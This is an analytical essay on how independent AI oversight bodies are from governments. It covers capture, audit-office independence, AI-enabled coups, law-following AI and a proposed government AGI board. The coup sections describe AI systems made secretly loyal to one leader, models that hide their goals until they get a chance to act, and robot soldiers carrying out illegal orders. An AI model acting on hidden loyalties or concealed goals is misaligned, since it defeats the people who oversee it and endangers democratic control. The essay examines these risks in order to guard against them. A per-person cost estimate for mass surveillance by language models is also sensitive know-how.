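# Frontier AI, State Power and the Independence of Oversight Bodies

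## What AI oversight is and what independence from the state means

AI oversight means inspecting and testing artificial intelligence, reporting on how organisations develop and use it, and in some cases making them stop. An oversight body is any organisation that does some of this work, whether a government office, an international inspectorate or a private testing group. Most current debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them.

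People disagree about who should oversee AI. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, compared five American proposals and found a different answer in each. In 2023, OpenAI left decisions about releasing a model to its own staff and a joint board with Microsoft. That year, three civil society groups wanted federal agencies to enforce the rules and outside auditors to keep checking systems after release.

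A government that oversees AI must be able to restrain the companies that own the most capable models, so it needs the power to demand access to those models, compel answers and halt a release. But the same government runs police forces, tax offices and intelligence services, all of which can use AI on citizens. A government too weak to use AI this way is probably also too weak to restrain the companies.

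The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described the general problem in *The Narrow Corridor*, arguing that liberty survives only if state and society grow strong together. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) charts countries by those two strengths. Britain stays inside the corridor throughout. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave it for state dominance, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with both state and society weak. These placements match the book's, but this only mildly supports the theory because the language model that produced them was very likely trained on the book.

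### Three jobs of oversight

The term "oversight" covers three different jobs. The first is overseeing the companies that build AI. The second is overseeing a government's own use of AI, for instance in policing or mass surveillance (collecting and analyzing information about whole populations instead of named suspects). The third is checking that states keep the promises they make to each other. Independence from the state matters in all three, but for different reasons.

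German data protection law used to have separate overseers for government and for companies. Federal and regional commissioners supervised public bodies, answered only to their parliaments and normally took no instructions from the offices they inspected. Other authorities supervised companies, and regional governments could review and replace those authorities' decisions. Germany defended this arrangement by arguing that an overseer of companies needs to be independent of the companies, and that review by a ministry is just the administration checking itself.

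The European Union's Court of Justice disagreed. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), it held that the overseers of companies had to be independent of the state as well, because a government may have its own stake in what a company does with data. The government may be the company's partner or customer, want its databases for tax collection or law enforcement, or treat it leniently because it matters to the regional economy. The judges added that the mere risk of political influence does damage, since officials who expect a ministry to overrule them may start deciding as the ministry would like. They called this "prior compliance".

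The ruling depended on the words "with complete independence" in one data protection directive, so it does not by itself bind any AI regulator. But its reasoning applies fairly well to them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments regulate AI companies on which they also depend for their operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. An overseer of companies therefore needs distance from the state's wishes. It also needs the state's legal power, because a company can turn away an inspector who has no legal authority.

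The case for independence is much simpler where the government itself uses AI, because the overseer is then inspecting the government. An overseer that answers to the minister whose programme it examines can do internal audit at best. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems in several political settings, found that AI-enabled authoritarian practice also occurs outside autocracies. Centralised systems directed by the executive, especially in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight altogether. Fragmented systems spread responsibility among so many parties that it is hard to hold any of them to account.

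States have no common government above them, so an international inspector needs independence from the state under inspection and may work for another one. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recall, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Each government could believe its own inspectors because they worked for a rival of the state they inspected. An inspectorate shared by many states is harder to protect, since any member may pressure it, especially one that pays much of the budget.

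An argument for independence in one of these jobs therefore does not automatically support it in another. Evidence that police forces misuse AI is a good reason for an independent overseer of the police, but it does not by itself show that the people who test a company's new model should work outside government.

The main bodies now working on frontier AI deal mainly with AI companies. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a private non-profit organisation in California. It is an external evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests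 an AI company's models or audits the company's safety practices.

### Five parts of independence

Nobody can check "independence" as such, but anyone can ask five narrower questions about an oversight body:

- Who appoints and removes its leaders?
- Who pays for it?
- Who grants it access to information?
- Who may publish its findings?
- Who can enforce a finding?

National audit offices, which examine their own governments' accounts, arrived at much the same list. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), from their world association, INTOSAI, covers security of tenure, adequate resources, unrestricted access to information and freedom over the content and timing of reports. Its enforcement provision is weaker, covering effective follow-up on the auditors' recommendations but not a power to give orders.

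The usual safeguard for leaders is removal protection, a rule that lets a government dismiss the head of a body only for stated causes, such as misconduct. Without effective protection, a new government can replace a body's whole leadership, as Greece's did with the board of the financial markets regulator after the March 2004 election. Hanretty and Koop (2012) collected such cases in *Shall the law set them free?* and found outright dismissals fairly rare. Governments far more often decline to reappoint someone, as Portugal's did with Abel Mateus, the chairman of its competition authority, after he had quarrelled with ministers over his action against former state utilities. Removal protection does not prevent this, but a long single term would help.

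A government can also control an oversight body less visibly, through its budget. The head of Denmark's environment agency, Steen Gade, resigned two years after a centre-right government took office, believing that it meant to deprive environmental work of funds. Charging the companies instead takes the budget out of the government's control but gives the companies influence over it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a pooled fund under an independent administrator, so that no AI laboratory pays its own examiners.

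Access that depends on a contract is easy to lose because, according to the same paper, the exceptions can grow until they cover everything that matters. This concern applies to frontier AI now. In May 2026 CAISSI, then still called CAISI, announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release under agreements with those companies.

An oversight body can lose its freedom to publish without any change in the law. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by early November 2026. A body that cannot publish can still warn its superiors, but it cannot reach the public if they ignore the warning.

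Enforcement can fail even when everything else is in order. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data about people with no established link to crime. EU legislators then amended Europol's rules so that member states could authorise the processing after the fact, as eucrim describes in *Spotlight EDPS Action for Annulment against Parts of New Europol Regulation*. The EDPS (2022) objected in a press release that the change overrode its order, and it sued. The EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the new provisions did not directly affect the supervisor, according to Agence Europe's *Protection of personal data, General Court of EU dismisses as inadmissible EDPS's action*. The order had no effect, even though nobody had sacked or silenced the supervisor.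 Whether this was evasion or legislators changing a law, as they are entitled to do, depends on how far an unelected supervisor ought to be able to bind an elected parliament.

### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the independence a statute or charter grants, through provisions such as fixed terms and a protected budget. Actual independence shows in a body's conduct, such as publishing findings against the government's wishes. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) lists signs of each. The formal signs can be found in legal texts and include the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal, and whether a minister can overturn a decision. Judging actual independence requires observing what happens in practice, for example how often people move between the regulator and politics or industry, and how partisan the appointments are.

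Regulators' formal independence often differs from their independence in practice. Maggetti (2007) compared 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so. Across the 16, formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians, but with so few cases, the estimate is too rough to rule out a moderate effect.

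Hanretty and Koop had a larger sample, 87 agencies in 17 countries. They could not observe political pressure directly, so they traced the careers of 321 chief executives and measured how long agency heads stayed in office and how often a change of government was followed by a change of head within six months. A long tenure may be a reward for obedience rather than a sign of independence, so they also looked into the executives who had served 12 years or more. They saw no sign of such a reward, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

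They found that legal protection helps modestly, but the country's rule of law, which includes whether the government respects its courts, had by far the largest effect. To make its financial regulator as independent as BaFin, Greece would have to give it the third-strongest legal protection in the sample and match Norway's rule of law.

The two studies are easier to reconcile given that formal and actual independence are almost unrelated in Hanretty and Koop's raw data (a correlation of 0.03). The benefit of a strong statute appears only after they adjust for the rule of law and the number of veto players (political actors who can block a decision). A likely reason is that governments tend to write stronger protections where there are fewer veto players, as Gilardi and Maggetti report. Strong statutes would then be most common where regulators have the least political protection, so a simple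 comparison would make the statutes look ineffective.

A good charter is worth having, but it cannot by itself establish whether a body is independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but the report is about a request that its officials report informally to a White House office.

### Capture

An oversight body is captured when it serves those it is meant to oversee. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 with a theory of how industries bend regulation to their own benefit. Companies have a strong interest in their regulator's decisions and plenty of money to spend on influencing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took millions from the energy company Enron while signing off Enron's books, and neither firm survived. Later, the American aviation regulator let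 Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues test for capture by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

Governments can capture oversight bodies too. An overseer of police surveillance that defers to the interior ministry is as captured as an aviation regulator that defers to a manufacturer.

Calling a body independent makes little sense without saying from whom. Every overseer needs money, information and some source of authority, and whoever supplies them gains influence over it. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that these influences compete. An agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one that is close to politicians should be far from industry. If the reverse also held, moving an AI overseer away from the state would bring it closer to the companies.

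The evidence for such a strict trade-off is thin. Hanretty and Koop tested a related idea, that agencies in economies with dense business networks would rely on industry and so gain freedom from politicians, but found that network density made no difference to their overall measure of agency independence. Gilardi and Maggetti themselves conclude that regulators are not systematically controlled by politicians or captured by industry.

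Dividing the work of oversight is another way to reduce the state's control over it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours private auditors, with governments setting standards for them and punishing negligent ones, partly because this prevents power over AI oversight from concentrating in a single institution.

Independence also does not make a body good at its work. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent by law and in practice, had strong powers and employed more than 2,500 people. Critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

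## The case that AI strengthens the state and its overseers must stand outside it

The main argument for keeping AI oversight out of the government's hands starts from how many people a government needs. It has five premises:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to watch, judge and coerce everyone else.
2. Those people can refuse orders, carry them out slowly or leak them.
3. AI can replace those people.
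4. Once it has, an important check on rulers disappears.
5. An overseer whom the ruler controls cannot restore that check.

The conclusion is that whoever oversees AI must stand outside the state. Premise 3 is the weakest, because nobody has yet replaced a whole police force or civil service with AI, and a ruler who tried might come to depend on a new set of people. The conclusion also does not follow from premise 5, since a court can be free of the ruler's control and still belong to the state.

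### What it costs to watch everyone

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, shows how many people surveillance used to take. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informants, according to the BStU, the federal agency that used to keep the Stasi's files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informants for 1989, replacing an older estimate of 174,000. East Germany had about 16.4 million people, so the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 people, and one employee or informant for about every 59.

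In the late 1980s, the Stasi could listen to at most 4,000 domestic phone calls at once and had nowhere near enough staff to analyse them, according to *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a book from the German Federal Archives. A thesis written inside the Stasi credited one mail inspector with reading about 800 letters a day, which the book describes as hard to believe as a regular workload. BStU's phrase "total surveillance" therefore describes the Stasi's aim more accurately than what it achieved.

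A language model can do the reading. Suppose a government already holds, as text, everything its people write and say. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a word or piece of a word, and 27,000 tokens is roughly 20,000 English words, a generous allowance for one person's day. The yearly cost of having a model read it all is:

people × tokens per person per day × price per token × 365

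For 16.4 million people at $0.10 per million tokens, this comes to about $16 million, or $178 a year for each person on the Stasi's full-time staff. The price is only an assumption, and more capable models cost more, so it is worth trying higher ones:

| Price per million tokens | Yearly cost | Cost per full-time Stasi employee |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $16 million | $178 |
| $1 | $162 million | $1,780 |
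| $10 | $1.6 billion | $17,800 |

Even the highest of these figures is below an ordinary full-time salary in a rich country.

The calculation leaves out the work of collecting the messages and conversations, which the government would have to do by tapping networks, compelling companies to hand over data, or buying it. It also leaves out the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 16,400 false alarms daily, which someone would have to check to avoid arresting people at random. The government would also need police to make arrests and guards to run prisons. So the calculation supports premise 3 for watching people but provides almost no evidence about judging and coercing them. Nor does it show that cheaper surveillance reduces protest, which would have to be measured separately.

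When AI can read conversations in bulk, a government can also find suspects by searching for a topic. The Stasi tapped particular people or phone numbers, so it needed a suspect before it could start. Schneier (2023) pointed out in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* that someone with stored, searchable conversations can instead ask who has discussed a topic in the past month and how the discussion has changed.

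### Refusals and leaks

The number of people involved matters because each of them might refuse. If each of *n* participants refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a ruler who needs 1,000 participants has about a 0.004% chance that nobody refuses. Cutting the number of participants to 10 raises that chance to about 90%.

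Refusals are not independent of one another. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explains why in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview that draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers facing a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters exploit this by capturing a radio station and announcing that they have already won, or by gathering the top commanders, telling them that everyone has agreed, and counting on nobody objecting. In the extreme case, where everyone copies everyone else, a thousand participants are no more likely to produce a refusal than one, and the chance that nobody refuses is 99%. The true figure for a thousand people must lie between that and the 0.004% for full independence, a range too wide to help much in planning or preventing a coup.

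Copying can also work against the ruler. Davidson thinks American soldiers would be very hard to recruit for a coup, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal to the Constitution. In East Germany in 1989, Stasi staff were heavily armed, but the Bundesarchiv recounts that they did not resist the opening of the Wall, the occupation of their offices or the abolition of their ministry.

The calculation fits leaks better than refusals. When one soldier refuses, another can usually take his place, but one leak may be enough to expose a plan. Lawfare notes that a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, and impeachment proceedings followed. The leak gave Congress the chance to act but didn't force it to, and the Senate acquitted Trump. During the 1980s, many Stasi informants got out by telling a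 friend or a pastor what they were doing, which made them useless as agents. In 1983, the Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, gave the security risk of a large staff as one reason for trying to stop the ministry from growing, according to Jens Gieseke in the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*.

A thousand copies of one AI model will tend to respond alike to the same order, so they count as roughly one participant in deciding whether to obey it. Whoever trains the model largely determines whether they all obey or all refuse.

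### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how this could end. It argues that if AI surpasses the best human experts at skills like weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and can control robots able to replace soldiers, it could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It gives three risk factors.

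One is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. In their example, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is doing the same. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, while others want them to obey the law. The developers train them to do both without settling which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots then carry out an illegal order that helps a coup, even if nobody was planning one when the robots were bought.

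Another is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until secretly loyal systems ended up in the armed forces. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. Davidson suggests in the interview that it might be enough for 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

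The last is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or outmanoeuvre their political opponents. They might not need much force, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out.

Most of the remedies divide up control. Forethought recommends that AI companies forbid their models to help with coups, audit models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and protect their systems even against their own senior executives. It also recommends that companies share their most capable systems with several independent groups. It says governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They should also build technical expertise in both the legislature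 and the executive, and avoid putting all frontier development into one central project unless other risks require it.

This reasoning is based on scenarios, so it shows how a coup might work but not how likely one is. It also only partly supports the case for overseers outside the state. Forethought regards heads of state as dangerous, but it sees the leaders of AI projects as the most likely source of secret loyalties and wants governments to watch them more closely. It also admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that safeguards can still stop the opportunity from arising. That seems right for rules adopted early, but much less so for rules that a government writes once it already has the robots.

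### Replacing officials or watching them

The United States government is not close to doing without its officials. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that AI use grew quickly between 2023 and 2025 but was still concentrated in a handful of large agencies, and that staff shortages, caution and low public trust were slowing its spread. Other governments have announced more ambitious plans, though governments often miss such targets. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials.

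Both examples come from *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), in which the political scientist Gunitsky summarises an article written with Bruce Schneier. It also makes the best objection to premise 3, which is that AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't judge the engineers' work. The engineers decide which threats the system flags and could delay a warning just as a rival makes his move. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne. Russia seems to have understood how much it needs such people. When IT specialists began leaving the country in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

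Many rulers will also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, are to run the UAE's giant new data centre. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A ruler who had replaced half his civil service with those models would have lost access to them during that time.

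This objection is right that rulers will still depend on somebody, but that dependence is less reassuring than it looks. Ten engineers are far fewer than a thousand officials, so by the simple calculation above, all ten will probably comply. Any who refuse may use their power for themselves, as the Roman guards did, which would do little for the public. Rulers may also come to need fewer engineers, since AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies.

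A ruler may be able to control officials through surveillance without replacing them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses because politicians cannot fully see what they think or do. Officials can stall an order, leak it or refuse to cooperate. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records once held in separate systems, so a leader can find and punish large numbers of disloyal officials. Nagawa proposes new legal protections designed for officials whose employer can read nearly everything they write.

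Monitoring officials is a more plausible route than replacing them, because it requires only existing data and software. China tried this with a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and, by Gunitsky's account, flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The case supports both sides, because the software identified officials who were still strong enough to get rid of it. Premise 3 becomes much stronger if it covers AI that can replace *or closely monitor* the people rulers depend on, though monitored officials may still act together.

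### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, discussed the same danger in June 2026. In the fourth section of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on the state and civil liberties, he argues that AI could suddenly confer enormous power and bypass the existing means of democratic control. A fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to question. Surveillance systems might infer the most private details of people's lives from data that is already widely available, a possibility that current civil liberties law does not anticipate.

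Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers as well as the chain of command. A court or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch", or the weapons' developers could train them to recognise legitimate authority, or both. Police and soldiers should never use fully autonomous weapons within their own country. An off switch is a strong safeguard if the people holding it are independent. But the essay does not say who would appoint the panel, and a president who could appoint and dismiss its members would in effect control the switch.

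Amodei wants to close a loophole in American law that lets the government buy data people have given to private companies and analyse it in bulk, since AI makes such data far more revealing. *The Frightening Future (i.e. Present) of AI Surveillance*, a blog post, describes an informal test in which Anthropic's model Claude went through search histories from a 2006 AOL release covering about 650,000 users, to see what private traits they disclosed. AOL had replaced the users' names with numbers, so it is hard to check how many of the inferences were right. A government that buys data might not care much about such errors, even though they would matter to the people it wrongly suspected. Mass surveillance was also at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

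Amodei's most unusual idea is that anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. He suggests basing this on due process or the right to a lawyer. Such access would help a small business contesting a fine, but would do nothing for someone under secret surveillance, who does not know there is anything to contest. Equal capability would also not help much if the government could run ten thousand copies and the defendant only one.

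Amodei has an obvious interest here, because limits on what governments may do with AI leave more power with the companies that make it. But in the essay he says that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he gives the East India Company as an example of a company that took on the functions of a state. He says AI companies need more internal checks than ordinary firms and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one model. Sceptics may reasonably want a check designed by someone else, since Anthropic designed the trust itself.

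### AI that obeys the law

If AI is going to replace soldiers and officials, developers could try to train it to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. This is the idea behind law-following AI. Forethought recommends such rules, and Amodei's proposal for weapons that respond to legitimate authority is similar. If the training worked, a ruler who gave an illegal order would be refused by the whole force at once, because copies of a model behave alike, and could not turn to a more compliant battalion.

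But someone has to define what is lawful. Davidson notes that current American law might well permit robot soldiers programmed to obey the commander-in-chief. If so, a president could use a law-abiding robot army for a coup, at least until the order was plainly illegal. People inside an institution can also easily mistake orders for law. The Stasi's mass opening of letters and tapping of phones generally broke East German law, according to the Bundesarchiv, but its staff believed they were acting lawfully because they were following ministerial instructions. The criminal provision on the secrecy of post and telephone calls did not apply to them, since it named only people working for the postal service. An AI agent trained on the ministry's instructions would presumably have made the same mistake faster.

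A ruler can also change the law. Davidson describes how a head of state can fill the courts and the legislature with supporters and then use them to remove the remaining limits, as happened over many years in Venezuela. AI that follows the law would enforce the new laws just as it enforced the old ones. Human officials sometimes refuse orders that are legal but wrong. An AI that did the same would apply its developers' moral judgement in place of the legislature's, which would alarm many people, with good reason.

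Telling AI to do nothing when the law is unclear does not help much either, because a small loyal group can win a coup if most of the armed forces stand aside. A better rule might be to obey a named court when orders conflict, but this only works if the court can decide quickly and the ruler does not control it. Someone must also check that the AI follows the rule, and Forethought warns that hidden loyalties may be very hard to detect when the developer is technically far ahead of its overseers. So law-following AI would still need an independent overseer to inspect how it was trained.

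### Outside the ruler's control, or outside the state?

East Germany also illustrates premise 5. On paper, public prosecutors supervised the Stasi's criminal investigations, but the Stasi had an effective veto over the appointment of the prosecutors and custody judges who handled its cases. The Bundesarchiv says their dependence on the Stasi's goodwill encouraged them to comply. Stasi investigators kept an official file and a private file on each case, and Stasi rules forbade them to show the prosecutor the private one, which held the sensitive material. In 1956 the deputy chief prosecutor, Bruno Haid, demanded that the Stasi stop interfering in the appointment of prosecutors, and in 1958 he lost his post.

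The prosecutors' weakness is good evidence that an overseer must be free of the ruler's control. The claim that it must also be outside the state needs a further premise, that a ruler with powerful AI could subdue the courts and the legislature too. East Germany's rulers controlled both without AI, and Venezuela shows that the same can happen in a democracy. The premise is much less obvious for a country whose courts regularly rule against its government. In such a country, the argument supports giving the off switch to judges or having the legislature do the inspecting, and courts and legislatures are both part of the state.

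Amodei does not draw the stronger conclusion either. The same essay wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but only for a limited list of risks and with protections against political favouritism. Either a government agency or private testers whom the government authorises and inspects would assess the models. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the "narrow corridor" idea to AI that matches the full range of human abilities. They warn that such AI might produce either a despotic state or one too weak to command obedience, as private groups with powerful AI become more powerful than it. An overseer outside the state would be safer from a despot, but if the state were too weak, nobody would enforce the overseer's findings.

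## The case for oversight run by elected governments

People who want elected governments to oversee AI argue that only governments can enforce an overseer's findings. They add that voters can remove a government but not a private evaluator, and that governments can act on secret warnings they could not share with outsiders. Many also think the more urgent danger is AI companies growing beyond public control.

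### Powers that only governments have

A government can demand access to an AI company's models, stop a training run, and fine or imprison people who lie to its inspectors, while a private evaluator can only ask for access. The political scientist Dave Karpf uses banks to illustrate the difference in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff, but banks let them in only because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines.

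Voluntary promises also fail if one company breaks them. On 29 September 2026, the leading American AI companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Two months later, as VandeHei and Allen noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. A company that slows down on its own may lose to a less careful rival. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A law that binds every company removes this problem within one country, though not between countries.

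The export-control order of June 2026, which no private evaluator could have issued, showed that the American government can stop a model already in use.

Legal power is of little use without experts who know what to look for. OpenAI has proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) the government's main evaluator of frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on that plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that the plan's obligations must be put in place in order and have prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. A government that orders companies to pass tests before it has anyone who can run them will have to trust the companies' own results.

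The argument from secrecy is that some evidence about AI is too dangerous to publish, such as signs that a foreign state is stealing a model or that a model can help design a weapon. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

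This argument is weaker than it looks, because governments also give security clearances to contractors and could give them to an outside evaluator's staff. But the government would choose whom to clear and could withdraw the clearance, so the evaluator would depend on its goodwill. Secrecy also weakens the case for relying on voters, who cannot punish a government for ignoring a warning they never heard about. Inspectors general, who audit American agencies from within, offer a partial remedy. The defence secretary must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, and they must be made public within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security.

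### The legitimacy argument

The most important argument for government oversight concerns who has the right to decide. It runs as follows:

1. Deciding whether a company may train or release a frontier model means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and for what benefit.
2. Experts can estimate the risk, but their expertise does not tell them how much of it other people should accept.
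3. Whoever makes that choice for everyone should answer to everyone.
4. The public can vote out a government but cannot dismiss a private evaluator.
5. So the choice belongs to an elected government.

Premise 2 relies on a distinction that the US National Research Council drew in 1983, in a report mainly about hazardous chemicals. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, risk assessment means describing a danger as accurately as possible, while risk management means weighing the danger against what people would give up to prevent it, which requires value judgements. Suppose a model could speed up cancer research but could also help someone make a dangerous virus. An evaluator can measure how much the model helps with the virus, but whether faster cures are worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic is a value judgement that no measurement can settle.

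If this is right, making an overseer independent does not get rid of unaccountable power. A panel of five experts who could halt any training run, and whom nobody could dismiss, might favour one company or be so cautious that it delayed a medicine millions of people need. The public would have no remedy, since it could not vote the panel out as it can a president.

The usual reply is that democracies already accept officials whom voters cannot dismiss. Judges keep their jobs after ruling against the government, and central bankers set interest rates without asking ministers. These officials answer to the law rather than to voters. A legislature defines their powers and can change them, elected politicians usually appoint them, and higher courts can overturn a judge's ruling.

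The reply succeeds against premise 4, because a body can be accountable even if voters cannot dismiss it. But the reply applies only to bodies that a legislature has set up. A private evaluator hired by a company has no mandate from a legislature, so the reply does not show that it has a right to make decisions for the public.

The reply is also strongest when the mandate is clear. If a central bank has an inflation target, anyone can see when it misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that there are no well-established methods for forecasting AI catastrophes. So if a legislature tells an AI regulator to prevent "unacceptable" risk, the regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable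 as well as measure it.

Independence from elected officials is not much of a problem for a body that only tests models and publishes the results, since those officials can still decide how to respond. It is a serious problem for a body that can halt development indefinitely. A sensible compromise would be to let an independent public body impose short halts and leave longer ones to elected officials.

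The argument for oversight by elected governments is strong for ordinary decisions about risk. It is much weaker when the danger is that a ruler will use AI to stay in power, because elections only restrain a government that has to win them fairly.

### Companies as the greater danger

Some people who worry about government abuse of AI still think companies are the more urgent problem. A few companies own the most capable models and use them before anyone outside has examined them. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack requires too much computing power to be practical, but a private company decided whether to tell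 the public about it.

Karpf was responding to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Amodei proposed evaluators embedded in AI companies, rules on pace that democratic governments and industry would work out together, and coordination with China. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the head of the company that is winning the race decide how fast it goes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, and Karpf comments that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

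Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, which already did the testing and auditing that Amodei wanted the government to require of other AI companies. And Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. Karpf would rather have the government use its existing powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. She suggested that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The journalist Timothy Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), likewise wants regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

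Karpf shows that Amodei has a conflict of interest, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rules. But the conflict doesn't show that the rules Amodei favours are bad, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still protect the public.

The claim that companies are escaping public control is mostly a forecast. Companies have no police or prisons, and Anthropic complied with the June order. This could change if a government came to rely on one company's AI for its defence, because it might then be unable to punish that company without weakening that defence.

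### A government project to build AI

Governments could take fuller control by building frontier AI themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse examines how the United States might do this safely, without taking a position on whether it should. The scenario is a single project, under direct government control, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. One advantage is that the government could stop the project at a dangerous point without worrying that an American competitor would carry on.

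A board of civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each major step by a supermajority. The developers would give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. They would submit one before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems, data or computing power.

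Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing this board in much the same way as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. If the AGI board also had five members and a supermajority meant two-thirds, approving a dangerous step would take four votes, so members from the president's party could not do it alone.

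The proposal would also let any member of the technical team halt a training run, although longer halts would need approval from more senior people. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously before a review panel, and could appeal if they lost. A special inspector general could audit the project. A separate division would track foreign progress, so that the developers could not exaggerate it to justify going faster.

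These measures protect much better against recklessness than against abuse of power. Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power needs serious thought but leaves it outside the paper's scope, and limits the board as far as possible to technical safety. If a president wanted to use AI to spy on political opponents, the board could object that the system was unsafe but not that the spying was wrong. The proposal does call for a plan in case a group inside the project attempts a coup. Responding might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Such a plan could stop a rogue project director but would do little to stop a president, who commands the military.

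### Amodei's November principles

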